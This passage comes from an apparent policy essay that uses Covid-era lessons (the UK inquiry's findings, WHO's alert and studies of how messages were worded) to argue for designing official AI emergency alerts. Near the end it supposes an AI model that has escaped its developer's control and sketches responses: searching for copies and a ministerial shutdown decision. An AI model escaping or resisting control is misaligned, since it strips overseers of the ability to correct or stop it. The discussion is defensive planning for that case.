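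Officials also gave too little thought to stopping a pandemic. They assumed that huge numbers of people would fall ill and planned for the consequences, such as shortages of hospital beds and places to store bodies. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought a government also needs a plan for when prevention fails. Because the scenario left out countermeasures, nobody had properly examined lockdowns before ministers had to decide on one. In 2022 a government board called this "a significant gap", noting that the economy had shrunk by 25 percent between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown.

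Some official documents gave unsupported reassurance. In risk assessments between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote that the health department had a national plan for dealing with SARS. When the inquiry asked for it, it received only two interim plans from public health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

These failures had causes besides the official wording. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. The health department also misjudged the science when it used SARS as its only model. A small team with the same data would have produced much the same two scenarios, whatever they were called. The inquiry recommended changing the method so that officials assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying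 on a single one.

The UK's response in February 2020 is stronger evidence against the idea that officials will act once a document mentions the deaths. By then, all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus, with very heavy loss of life. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 2 Report* that the governments still failed to appreciate the danger or respond with urgency. Like the Independent Panel, she called February a lost month.

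Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service at the time, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Officials spent time debating the odds when they could have been preparing for the worst case. The same could easily happen with AI. If an administrative note gives a 1 percent chance of "total loss of human life", a committee could spend a year arguing over whether the figure should be 0.1 percent and never ask who has the authority to shut a system down.

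### Frightening the public, and giving people something to do

During the pandemic, Charles Dorison and colleagues also tested wording on the public, collecting answers from 15,929 people in 84 countries for *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety* (2022). Everyone read health advice about the virus, but some read what they could lose by ignoring it ("you can endanger yourself and others") and others read what they could gain by following it ("you can protect yourself and others").

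People who read about losses felt more anxious, but the wording had little or no effect on their attitudes to policy, their intention to follow the advice or their interest in learning more about the risks. The researchers found the same pattern across three versions of the messages and 560 ways of processing and analysing the data.

This experiment isolated the effect of wording better than most AI studies, because both messages recommended the same steps for the same disease. It supports the view that changing the wording can alter people's feelings more easily than their behavior. However, people in 2020 were already hearing about the virus all day, and many were already following the advice, so one more sentence could change little. The experiment also compared two plain messages and did not test administrative language.

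Messages that made an action easy did better. In *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), Hengchen Dai and colleagues randomly assigned patients of a Californian health system to receive either no reminder or a text message saying they could get a vaccine, with a booking link. In the first trial, of 93,354 people, the reminder raised the share who booked an appointment within six days by about 6 percentage points and the share vaccinated within four weeks by 3.6 points. Reminders worked slightly better when their wording suggested that a dose already belonged to the reader. Adding a video intended to overcome doubts about the vaccine had no detectable further effect.

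These patients needed only a few minutes to book, while a legislator who wants to regulate AI has to find allies and get a bill through committee. The comparison still suggests that the January declaration achieved so little because it gave governments a warning and some advice, but no obvious next step that they had already agreed to take.

### What an official AI alert would need

No international body can declare an AI emergency the way WHO can declare a health emergency. If governments create such an alert, the experience of 2020 suggests that choosing a name for it will be easier than making sure officials know what it means before they first receive it. South Korean officials knew what WHO's alert meant because of SARS and the later MERS outbreak, but officials elsewhere apparently did not know that it was the highest alert WHO could issue.

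They also need to agree in advance on what to do. For example, an alert about a model that had escaped its developer's control might require other developers to check their own systems for the same fault within 48 hours, cloud companies to look for copies, and a named minister to decide whether to order a shutdown. Alex Sobel's proposed amendment in Britain covers only the shutdown decision, and an incident report under California's law does not oblige anyone to shut anything down.

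If an AI alert automatically requires data centres to shut down, officials may hesitate to issue it. WHO's experts may have been similarly cautious in January 2020, since the regulations require them to consider the risk of interfering with travel and trade. A scale with several levels would help if the lower levels also required some action. The Independent Panel recommended regular drills for health emergencies, with officials correcting any weakness immediately. Drills would also be an inexpensive way to test the wording of alerts. Governments could send a mock AI alert to a few hundred officials, with the wording assigned at random, and record who responds.
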